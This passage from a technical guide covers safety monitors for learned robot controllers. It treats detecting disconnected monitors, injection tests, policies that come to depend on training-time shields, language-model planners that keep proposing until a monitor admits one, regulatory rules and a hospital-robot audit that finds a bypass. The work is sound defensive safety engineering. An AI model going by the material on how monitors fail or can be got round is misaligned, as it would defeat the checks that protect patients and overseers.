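The comparison needs some tolerance because wheel measurements are noisy and clocks that differ by 50 milliseconds produce an apparent speed error of 0.05 metres per second during braking. A reasonable rule for this robot would flag when the measured speed exceeds the expected speed by more than 0.1 metres per second for longer than 0.2 seconds. Without a tolerance, the script would report every normal stop, and people would soon ignore its reports.

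### What zero interventions means

A month without interventions may mean that the policy slows down for people by itself, that the robot met nobody, or that the monitor has stopped working.

How much a quiet day reveals depends on how often a working monitor would normally intervene. Suppose there is a 1% chance beforehand that the monitor is dead, and a working one intervenes five times a day on average. If interventions occur independently, a working monitor has a quiet day with probability $e^{-5}$, or about 0.7%. After one such day, the chance that the monitor is dead is

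$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.0067} \approx 60\%.$$

If the policy is so good that a working monitor intervenes only once in ten days, the same day without interventions raises the chance from 1% to only 1.1%. Counting interventions therefore becomes a less useful check on the monitor as the policy improves. If an update both improved the policy and disconnected the monitor, interventions would drop as the developers hoped, so the drop would not reveal the disconnection.

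A steady number of interventions doesn't prove that the monitor is connected either, since a monitor in report-only mode can log the usual number of verdicts. It is better for the engineer to replay the stored scans, find every moment when a person was within two metres and the policy proposed more than 0.3, and check how often the wheels slowed. They should have slowed close to 100% of the time, whether the policy is good or bad. But a very good policy may produce too few of these moments to learn anything from.

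Scheduled test commands should trigger the monitor at a known rate. Suppose a test program sends three excessive commands a day near the dummy. If the log shows an intervention for each test and no others, and the wheels slowed each time, then the monitor was connected during the tests and the lack of other interventions that day has a harmless explanation. If any of the three is missing from the log, or the wheels didn't slow, the monitor or its connection has failed.

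The test command has to be indistinguishable to the monitor from any other command. If it is labeled as a test, a programmer may have written a separate branch for it, and the test would exercise that branch instead of the normal one. The test program can keep its own list of sequence numbers so engineers can later separate test interventions from real ones.

### Risks and nuisance of testing live equipment

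If the monitor has failed, the robot carries out the test command. Commanding it to drive towards a nurse at 1.5 metres per second would test the monitor clearly, but would put the nurse at unacceptable risk. The command should exceed the limit by just enough to measure, in a place where carrying it out does no harm. At 0.5 metres per second the robot can stop within 13 centimetres, so the test program can let it drive one metre past the point where it should have slowed, and then stop it well short of the dummy if the monitor hasn't reacted.

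A stored scan of a person is more convenient for testing the monitor than a dummy, but while it replaces the live scan, the monitor can't detect real people. The test program should instead add the stored person to the live scan. The extra points can make the monitor more cautious, but they don't hide anyone.

Some tests interrupt operation. *Perfect proof test procedure* warns that the test will stop a running motor, which is acceptable at a loading bay but dangerous on a motorway. E-Gas permits stopping the engine only when no other controllable reaction is available, so it makes sense to test the shut-off paths at start-up. The hospital robot can run its tests when it leaves the dock, before it carries a blood sample into a lift.

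Test pulses can stop a machine by accident. The Kollmorgen drive treats a pulse outside its limits as a real stop request. SEW-EURODRIVE's *Use of safety controllers* allows pulses of up to 1 millisecond but recommends 0.8 milliseconds, because the controllers that produce them aren't perfectly accurate.

False alarms add up across a fleet. A robot tested every 8 hours goes through 1,095 tests a year. If one test in 1,000 fails on a healthy robot, each robot has about one false alarm a year, and a hospital with 50 robots has about one a week. Staff who have to rescue a healthy robot every week may ask for the tests to be turned off, in which case a weekly test that they tolerated would have been more useful.

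E-Gas distinguishes an assumed defect from a confirmed one and calls for a suitable reaction to each. This can reduce the nuisance without ignoring a failed test. After one failed test, the hospital robot could keep to 0.3 metres per second everywhere, enforced by a limit in the motor drives that doesn't depend on the monitor, and repeat the test at the dock. If the test fails again, the robot stays there until an engineer has found the cause.

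## Repeating the checks when the controller is retrained or replaced

When the robot's maker retrains the policy, millions of numbers in the network may change at once, and nobody can list what the robot will now do differently. After a technician replaces a motor drive, by contrast, the hospital knows what changed. Safety engineers normally change a critical system as little as possible and document every change, but Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, point out that machine learning encourages frequent retraining with no record of what each round changed.

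A learned controller also adapts to its training setup, so if a monitor corrected its commands during training, it may depend on those corrections. Losing the connection to the monitor can then do much more harm than it would with a controller that drives safely by itself.

### Which action the training software records

Suppose the hospital robot's policy trains with the monitor running and outputs a speed of 1.5 metres per second next to a person. The monitor cuts this to 0.3, nobody gets hurt, and the policy receives its reward for making progress. The training software has to store an action with that outcome, which could be either 1.5 or 0.3.

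*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options for filters that choose the closest safe action. A developer can treat the filter as part of the environment, like friction in the wheels. The software then stores the proposed action, 1.5, and the learning algorithm needs no changes. The developer can instead treat the filter as part of the policy. The software then stores the corrected action, 0.3, and the algorithm may also have to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the corrected one. In the paper's experiments, that calculation made training 3 to 12 times slower.

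Both options suffer from what Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing, in which several proposals lead to the same safe action. Near a person, proposals of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 all become 0.3, so they produce the same movement and the same reward. Many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an action will bring, and then adjust the policy towards actions with higher estimates. If the software stores proposals, an accurate critic gives 1.5 the same value as 0.3, and nothing pushes the policy back below the cap. If the software stores corrected actions, the critic never has to evaluate 1.5, but the adjustment has to pass through the filter. For a proposed speed $v$ above the cap,

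$$\frac{d}{dv}\min(v,\ 0.3) = 0,$$

so the algorithm multiplies the adjustment by zero and the proposal stays where it is. Only the direction in which the filter corrects is lost, and the robot's turn rate can still improve.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same either way. For some algorithms that learn randomised policies, even the individual training steps are identical. For policies that always choose the same action in the same situation, when they took no extra measures, storing proposals worked better in three of their four simulated tasks. They say this is because a real critic is never accurate enough to be completely flat, while the zero in the formula is exact.

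The usual extra measure is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the proposal and the safe action. When a policy had to balance a simulated quadrotor, the filter intervened about 194 times in an average run without a penalty and 46 times with the largest penalty tested. In a navigation task, however, the same penalty raised interventions from 84 to 97. A developer has to count the interventions rather than assume that a penalty has taught the policy to stay within its limits.

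The choice of what to store also matters after training. A record that pairs "1.5 next to a person" with "no harm done" is true only of the robot with its monitor. If an engineer later reuses the data to train a policy for a robot with a weaker monitor, the new policy learns that full speed near people is safe. The training log should therefore contain the monitor's version and, like the operating log, both the proposed and the executed command.

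A shield placed before the policy removes unsafe actions from its options, so the policy's choices don't need correcting. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe TempestPy, a software library for training with a shield either before or after the policy. A shield before the policy requires a learning algorithm that can work with a restricted list of actions, while one after it works with any algorithm but can bias the learning. A policy trained with the restricted list never tries the unsafe actions, so it does not learn to avoid them and could choose them if the list were removed.

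### What a lost connection costs

Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured this drawback in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Their shield calculates how likely each available turn is to lead to a collision soon afterwards, and blocks the risky ones. The researchers trained four policies with rewards that encouraged cutting off the opponent. Two of the policies also lost 100 points during training for every action the shield blocked. The researchers then played 1,000 games with each policy, with and without the shield.

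| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield with penalties | 741 | 925 |

The four policies perform almost equally well with the shield on, so testing the complete system wouldn't reveal which of them depend on it. With the shield off, the policy trained behind a plain shield won 172 fewer games than the one trained without a shield.

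A snake can lose by eating too slowly as well as by colliding, so wins don't measure safety alone. Könighofer and colleagues also counted collisions at regular intervals during training, with the shield off, and the policies trained behind a shield had more. The penalties helped only partly. The researchers suggest one possible reason is that a penalty falls on an action that might lead to a collision several moves later, which makes the danger harder to learn than an actual crash would.

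The gap can be much wider. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross a shared space without hitting obstacles or each other. They used a standard algorithm to train a policy with a safety filter in place, then removed the filter. With three robots and four obstacles, the unfiltered policy collided in 98.3% of episodes, although all its robots still reached their goals.

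Gadipudi and colleagues wanted a policy that doesn't need the filter, because a joint filter for twenty robots requires data from all of them and uses a third of each control period. Their method has two parts:

1. The policy learns only from executed actions, so it never gets credit for an unsafe proposal that the filter corrected.
2. The software invents near-collisions, which are missing from the training data because the filter prevents them. It calculates what the filter would do in each and trains the policy to imitate the answer. This is the distillation in the paper's title.

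Learning from executed actions alone cut the collision rate from 98.3% to 8.0%, and distillation reduced it to zero. Across six settings with one or three robots, policies that relied on local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes. Small real drones completed 17 of 18 flights without contact, although some of those flights used policies that could see the whole scene. The main drawback was that the policies were cautious, and only 93% of the robots reached their goals in the hardest setting.

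The formula for injection tests puts an upper bound of about 0.17% on the collision rate after 1,800 episodes without a collision, but the bound applies only to situations like those in the test. A policy trained with three robots collided in 7% of episodes when sixteen robots shared the space. A hospital corridor at visiting time could differ from the training scenes at least as much, so distillation is a weak reason to remove the filter.

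It is a better reason to worry less about losing the filter. Suppose a fault disconnects the filter in 1% of runs. In the three-robot setting, the standard policy would collide in almost 1% of all runs, while the policy that learned only from executed actions would collide in 0.08%. But a working filter rarely has to correct a distilled policy, so scheduled test commands become more important.

In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach and never remove the filter used in training. In their simulated game, two four-legged robots each try to reach the other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Against a pool of alternatives, their policy won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90.0%.

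The alternatives had trained without the filter. Adding it afterwards made them up to 22.4 percentage points safer and changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a second game, with one attacker and one defender, adding the filter afterwards cut the best alternative's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%. According to Wu and colleagues, policies that never trained with the filter keep proposing actions that it has to correct. Their own policy, tested on a real robot playing against a person, succeeded in 7 of 10 trials in each role and was safe in 8 trials as attacker and 9 as defender.

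These results are a good argument for using the same filter in training and in service. They don't show what happens if the filter is disconnected, because Wu and colleagues tested their own policy only with the filter on. The results from Snake and from the crossing robots suggest that the policy could do badly without it.

### A better driver can make the monitor less effective

Even a monitor that stays connected may prevent a smaller share of accidents after the controller improves. Terrosi and his co-authors saved a simulated car's driving network at five stages of its training and sent each version through 2,400 test scenarios without a monitor. They then replayed the recorded commands with a monitor that used a laser scanner and could brake during the last two seconds before a crash. In normal traffic, the second and fifth versions compared as follows:

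| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Share of crashes the monitor prevented | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

The last row is the first row multiplied by the share of crashes the monitor missed, for example $0.29 \times 0.43 = 0.125$. On its own, the network had become 42% safer, but the car as a whole had become slightly less safe.

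That last difference is small enough to be due to chance. It was larger with twice as many vehicles on the road. In that traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. Averaged over four traffic conditions, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 per kilometre for the second version to 0.174 for the fifth. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was as effective with the fifth version as with the second would have predicted 0.107.

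Terrosi and colleagues think the network learned to handle many of the hazards the monitor could also handle, and that the remaining ones were harder. They offer the numbers only as proof that this can happen, since their car crashed far more often than a real car would be allowed to. Their setup also left out accidents the monitor might cause by braking for no reason. They conclude that engineers have to test the controller and the monitor together after every change to the controller.

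In accident statistics, this effect would look much like the effect of disconnecting the monitor. A connection test can distinguish the two. If injected commands still slow the wheels after retraining, the monitor has probably become less effective for another reason.

Wan and colleagues' bound on violations still holds when the controller changes, but it assumes a certified set of safe actions, which the car's monitor did not have. The monitor's 76% was an average over the hazards that one particular network created.

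### A controller that tries again

A new controller can also weaken a monitor just by making more proposals. Some planners, including those based on language models, propose another action whenever the monitor rejects one. Suppose the monitor wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals and its errors are independent. It rejects ten bad proposals in a row with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, so the chance that it admits at least one is

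$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

If each proposal independently carries a 5% risk, the risk over fifty proposals is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or 92%. Wan and colleagues use this example to show that checking each proposal does not limit the total risk from a controller that keeps making proposals. If the old controller made one proposal in a given situation and the new one makes up to ten, the risk rises from 5% to up to 40% without any change to the monitor.

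The result depends heavily on whether the monitor's errors are independent. If a single bad scan makes the monitor misjudge every proposal, fifty attempts are no more dangerous than one. At the other extreme, if no two errors coincide, the probabilities add up to 50% after ten proposals and 100% after twenty. The hospital robot's speed cap is close to the first case, because either the scan shows the person and the monitor caps every fast proposal, or it doesn't and the monitor caps none. If a monitor runs a new random simulation for each proposal, its errors are closer to independent.

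Wan and colleagues' certified set avoids the problem because the monitor determines the set before the controller chooses. A simpler remedy is to limit the number of proposals per decision and make the check on each one correspondingly stricter. With at most ten proposals and an error rate of 0.5% for each, the total risk per decision is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent.

### Which tests to rerun

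A test result carries over to a new version only if nothing it depended on has changed. After any change, the robot should also stay out of service until someone has injected one plausible but unsafe command on every path and watched the real wheels respond. The table lists what else to rerun.

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| Weights only | The monitor's effectiveness and false alarms with the new policy; the policy without its monitor, in simulation |
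| Action format | The tests for new weights, and every injection at the policy's output, including wrong units, each position in a chunk and commands left over after a stop |
| Control rate | The tests for new weights, and every test of delays, timeouts, and frozen or missing commands; every limit that applies per command |
| Monitor | Every injection on every path, the software tests with deleted checks, and the shut-off path; then the tests for new weights |
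| A different kind of controller | Everything above, and a count of how many proposals it makes per decision |

New weights need the fewest connection tests because they don't alter the route from the policy's output to the wheels. But an engineer has to confirm that only the weights changed. They can do this by comparing checksums (short codes calculated from a file's contents) for the wrapper, the launch files and the monitor's settings with those from the last full test. If any checksum differs, the engineer has to find out what changed and rerun the tests for that change too.

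Running the new policy without its monitor in simulation shows how much harm a lost connection would do. If the hospital robot's old policy passed people too fast in 5% of unmonitored runs and the new one does so in 60%, the new policy depends much more on the monitor, so the hospital should test the connection more often.

A change in action format is dangerous because the new numbers can look normal. In Wu and colleagues' robot, the policy outputs target positions for twelve joints, and software converts them into increments before the filter checks them. If a new policy produced increments directly and nobody removed the conversion, the software would treat those increments as target positions, and the filter would check the wrong values. Changing the policy's inputs can cause the same problem if the monitor also uses them. TempestPy's users write a function that translates the robot's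 observations into the simplified state that the shield uses. If the observations are reordered for a retrained policy but the function isn't updated, the shield may approve actions for a state the robot isn't in.

The control rate matters because a filter can correct a command only once per step. Gadipudi and colleagues simulated a worst-case sideways approach at twenty steps a second, and the robot used up 8 to 10 centimetres of a 10-centimetre safety margin. Their bound on this loss of margin grows with step length, so ten steps a second could exhaust the margin. A higher rate can also be dangerous because it loosens any per-command limit, such as LeRobot's.

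A change to the monitor requires the most tests, because it also changes the behaviour of a policy that relies on its corrections. Suppose the hospital raises the speed cap near people from 0.3 to 0.5 metres per second. A policy that has learned to propose 0.3 near people will probably keep driving at 0.3. A policy that has always proposed 1.5 and relied on the monitor to lower it will pass people at 0.5 as soon as the cap changes, so its maker should retrain it with the new cap before it returns to the ward.

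## What an independent auditor should ask to see

Suppose the hospital hires an auditor before it lets the retrained robot back onto the ward. The robot's maker claims that no command reaches the actuator unless the monitor has passed it. This claim is too loose to check, because a disabled Nav2 monitor republishes every command unchanged and could be said to pass them all. "Passed" should mean that an active monitor approved the same value that the actuator then received. The claim also needs an exception for the emergency stop, which should work whatever the monitor is doing. Finally, it should name the robot, software versions and operating modes it covers.

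### Five pieces of evidence

The auditor should start with a drawing of the command path and check it against the running robot. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are a useful template. They require the manufacturer to list every output that the driving system controls and to explain whether it controls each one directly or through another vehicle system. If signals share a line and their priority could affect safety, the manufacturer must also state that priority. On the hospital robot, the auditor would run every mode in turn and compare the programs writing to the motors with those on the drawing.

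An AI model may have produced the drawing from the code. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend using such models to draft interface descriptions, but insist on checking the drafts against how the system behaves. Even when the drawing matches the observed behavior perfectly, this check can miss a program that runs only occasionally, or a command that one of the known programs generates itself.

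The second item is a list of the modes in which the monitor is off or only reporting, including service modes. For each mode, the auditor needs to know who can start it, what ends it and what protects people in the meantime. What ends it matters most, since the trouble at Buncefield came from a test lever that nobody had secured after use. The list will omit any mode that everyone has forgotten, so the auditor should compare it with the monitor's on/off state in the logs. If docking is supposed to turn the monitor off for 40 seconds at a time but the log shows it off for three hours, either the list is wrong or the switch is faulty.

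The auditor should ask for results showing that the tests failed when they should have, for instance after someone deleted the call to the monitor. Such a result shows that the tests would detect that particular fault, but not that the real robot is wired like the simulated one.

Next, the auditor should ask for the injection results measured at the wheels. They should compare these results with the drawing and the list of modes, and count any path or mode without a result as untested.

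Service records come last because the auditor needs the earlier items to interpret them. They should include every mismatch between the sent command and the measured speed, the number of commands compared, and the results of the connection test run after each update or repair. The records cover situations that no tester thought of, but they can't show how the robot would respond to a dangerous command that the policy never sent.

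### Reading, watching and choosing

An auditor learns the most by choosing the test. These documents describe what the maker believes about the robot. Watching a test the maker chose shows the auditor only that one path worked that day, and the maker will naturally choose a path it understands.

Suppose the robot has twelve combinations of path and mode, and one of them bypasses the monitor without anybody knowing. If the maker demonstrates the three combinations it uses most, it will probably miss the bypass. If the auditor picks three at random, the chance of finding it is 25%. Testing all twelve is better when there are so few, and is certain to find the bypass if it is open every time. All of this assumes that the list of combinations includes the bypass.

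Existing approval rules mix the three. Under UN Regulation 171 on driver assistance (also on EUR-Lex), the approval authority selects which functions to test but normally has to follow the manufacturer's test procedures. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the authority sets the test parameters itself, such as the vehicle's speed and the position of the target. It also spot-checks the manufacturer's safety argument, and a testing organisation performs or witnesses the tests.

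### What the rules require in December 2026

An aviation standard comes closest to the maker's claim. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) describes runtime assurance mainly for uncrewed aircraft. A switch passes on the output of either the learned controller or a fallback. The switch may take instructions only from the monitor, and its output may come only from the source the monitor selected. The designer must also quantify delays from sensor input to the end of the recovery. ASTM lists the 2021 edition as active.

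These requirements stop at the switch's output, so the switch can meet them even if another program can move a control surface without going through it. F3269 excludes the integration of hardware and software from its scope and leaves verification to "acceptable engineering practices", with no specific test of the connection. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the drafting group considered implementation outside its task. That is understandable in a standard meant for many kinds of aircraft, but an auditor can't treat compliance with F3269 as proof that the monitor is connected.

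F3269 also allows a monitor to check only the aircraft's behaviour, not the learned controller's commands. Such a monitor never approves a command, so the auditor has to test instead that nothing from the learned controller reaches the actuator once the monitor has selected the fallback.

If the monitor does check commands, it receives a copy that has gone through an input manager, which may drop invalid values or bring others into range, while the switch receives the original. Nagarajan and colleagues, who wrote while the group was still debating this routing, stress that the input manager is not supposed to change the command. But if a programmer mistakenly made it clip a command of 5 to 1.5, the monitor would approve 1.5 and the switch would forward 5. This is a good reason to inject an out-of-range command, even though such commands are weak evidence on the hospital robot.

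UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, the standard defines no pass/fail criteria for safety. ANSI, the US standards body, describes the assessment as checking that the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. UL 4600 calls for fault injection, but a well-formed safety case could rely on faults injected only at the policy's output. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), now has historical status, so an auditor should ask which edition a maker's assessment used.

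ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends fault injection to check that safety mechanisms work, most strongly for the functions with the highest risk. Injecting a dangerous command from the learned controller would test the connection between the controller and the safety monitor, but breaking a sensor wire might not.

The European aviation regulator, EASA, published non-binding guidance on machine learning in 2024. One way it suggests to reduce leftover risk is to monitor a learned component's output and hand over to a conventional backup. The EU's Machinery Regulation, due to replace the Machinery Directive in January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The hospital robot's controller is learned but its monitor is hand-written, so its maker may not need an outside assessment.

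Rules for road vehicles give authorities more direct means of testing. Under Regulation 2022/1426, the authority checks how the vehicle reacts to a fault in a single unit by applying the signals that the faulty unit would send. If the unit is the computer that runs the learned controller, and the signal is a dangerous command, this is the injection test an auditor wants. But the regulation does not specifically mention that computer. If the monitor runs on the same computer, a false signal applied at the computer's output bypasses both programs and doesn't test the connection between them. The regulation also requires that, if the manufacturer responds to a fault by removing the automated driving function, all of that function's control signals be inhibited.

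These details come from the 2022 text. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended it in March 2026, so an auditor should work from the amended version.

UN Regulation 171 contains a similar fault check, which the authority must carry out itself on at least one unit, but the authority is not allowed to test several units failing at once. So it could disable the monitor and see whether the car reacts, but it could not also make the learned controller's computer send a dangerous command.

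The newest rules, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, are parallel texts that cover automated driving worldwide. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN forum adopted them in June 2026 and that officials expected them to enter into force in January 2027. Regulation 185 was still pending in December because a notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object. Global Technical Regulation 26 takes effect only through each country's own rules, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

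The new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to a co-chair of the drafting group in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Sidley reports that the draft allowed authorities to require demonstrations, audits or more tests. An authority that asks for an injection on every path can probably get one, but another authority could approve a similar car without it. This matters more under Regulation 185 than under a national rule because a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks.

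In October 2026 the European Commission listed testing safety cases and generating evidence among the points that needed more work, according to an overview on GlobalAutoRegs. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes that an automated driving system may not rely on self-modifying, real-time learning. This restriction already helps auditors, because the controller they examine should stay the same until the next update.

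### How independent, and with how much access

The weakest form of outside control in use is a condition on copying the software. For example, comma.ai requires modified versions of openpilot to keep and pass the full safety test suite. The company's *Safety* page also requires developers who change the safety code to add whatever tests their changes need. Developers who break the rules lose access to comma.ai's servers, and so do their users. This requires almost no resources, and it stops a developer from quietly deleting an inconvenient test.

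The test-suite rule and the ban still fall well short of an audit. The developer runs the tests, and a ban from the servers has little effect on someone who doesn't use them. The test-suite rule applies only to changes in one folder of code, so a developer could add a second route to the car's bus outside that folder without triggering it.

People disagree about whether an assessor must come from outside the company. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* says the assessor need not be external, and Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* confirms that an employee may do the job. The approach that UL 4600 grew out of included external assessment, partly for transparency and partly to preserve lessons. UL revised the wording on external and independent assessment in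 the 2022 edition. ISO 26262 does not require an outside company either, but at its strictest level the assessor must be independent of the responsible department's management, resources and release authority.

An insider knows where the old code is, can repeat the tests after every update, and costs less. But an insider may share the team's assumptions. An outsider might have asked Boeing to retest its alert in a cockpit without the optional dial. However, an outsider paid by the manufacturer has a reason to avoid raising problems.

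How much an auditor should be allowed to see is harder to settle. UL 4600 doesn't require a developer to show the technical content of its safety case to anyone outside the company. Developers worry about trade secrets, and they have a reasonable concern about security, because a complete list of the routes by which commands reach the motors would help an attacker. Auditors answer that they can't choose sensible tests without that list.

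Under UN Regulation 171, the manufacturer hands over a basic set of documents, including a description of the links to other vehicle systems, and keeps the confidential analysis on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it. This arrangement should satisfy most developers in a connection audit, because the auditor needs the launch files, the wiring, the code between the policy and the motors, and permission to measure the wheels, but not the network's weights or training data, which developers usually most want to protect.

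For this claim, the right to choose the tests probably matters more than who employs the assessor. An employee who can inject a command anywhere and hold back a release is likely to find more than an outsider who watches a demonstration. The case for an outsider is stronger when strangers bear the risk, as patients do in the hospital, because they cannot otherwise know whether the employee had that freedom.

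### An audit of the hospital robot

Suppose the maker has fixed the earlier faults. The docking and joystick programs now send their velocities through the monitor, and the correction for heavy loads comes before it. The hospital's auditor has two days with the robot and works through the evidence in order:

1. **Drawing.** The auditor lists the programs writing to the base driver in normal driving, docking, manual control and lift travel. The monitor is the only one each time, and only the base driver writes to the internal bus.
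2. **Modes.** The maker's list has one mode with the monitor off, which is charging. The logs agree.
3. **Failing tests.** A programmer deletes the line that applies the speed cap, and the test suite fails because the simulated base receives 1.5 metres per second.
4. **Injection.** In each of the four driving modes, the maker injects a command for 0.8 metres per second with a dummy a metre away. The wheels slow to 0.3 every time.
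5. **Service records.** The robot drove for 10 hours a day for 30 days, which at 20 commands a second makes 21.6 million commands. On 41 occasions the wheels turned faster than the sent command for longer than 0.2 seconds, always within a metre of a lift door.

The maker's engineer suggests that the wheels slipped on the metal sill of the lift. This is plausible, and 41 mismatches in 21.6 million commands would be easy to dismiss, but the auditor can check the explanation by asking for a recording of the internal bus. If the wheels had slipped, the target speeds on the bus would still match the commands. The recording shows targets of 0.8 metres per second at moments when the monitor had allowed only 0.3, which wheel slip doesn't explain.

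The extra speed comes from the base driver. Years earlier, robots kept getting stuck on lift sills, so a programmer added a routine to free them. If the wheels stay still for two seconds despite a forward command, the base driver raises the target to 0.8 for a second and a half. The drawing shows the base driver only as a box that converts velocities into wheel speeds. The earlier checks missed the routine because no second program was involved, the simulated base didn't contain the routine, and nobody had held the wheels still during an injection.

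The auditor now chooses a test in which the robot stands against a low bar on the floor, with the dummy 1.5 metres ahead, and receives a forward command that the monitor caps at 0.3 metres per second. After two seconds the robot climbs over the bar and accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, reaching 0.8 metres per second after 32 centimetres. It holds that speed until it has travelled 88 centimetres, then slows to 0.3 about 35 centimetres from the dummy. A patient waiting half a metre from the lift would have been hit at 0.8 metres per second. The stored scans show somebody within two metres on 9 of the 41 occasions.

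This is a bypass, and the policy can trigger it by continuing to drive against whatever is blocking the wheels, including someone's foot. The maker moves the routine into a separate program that sends its push command to the monitor's input. With the dummy in place, the wheels now stay at or below 0.3, and the robot may have to wait for the person to move before crossing the sill. The auditor repeats the test without the dummy, and the push should still reach 0.8. The auditor then runs both versions in all four driving modes.

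The maker adds the bar test to its release checks and updates its other robots. The auditor rejects the original claim and signs a narrower one for this robot. The new claim lists the four driving modes, the paths and commands tested, and the software checksums, and it lapses as soon as any checksum changes.
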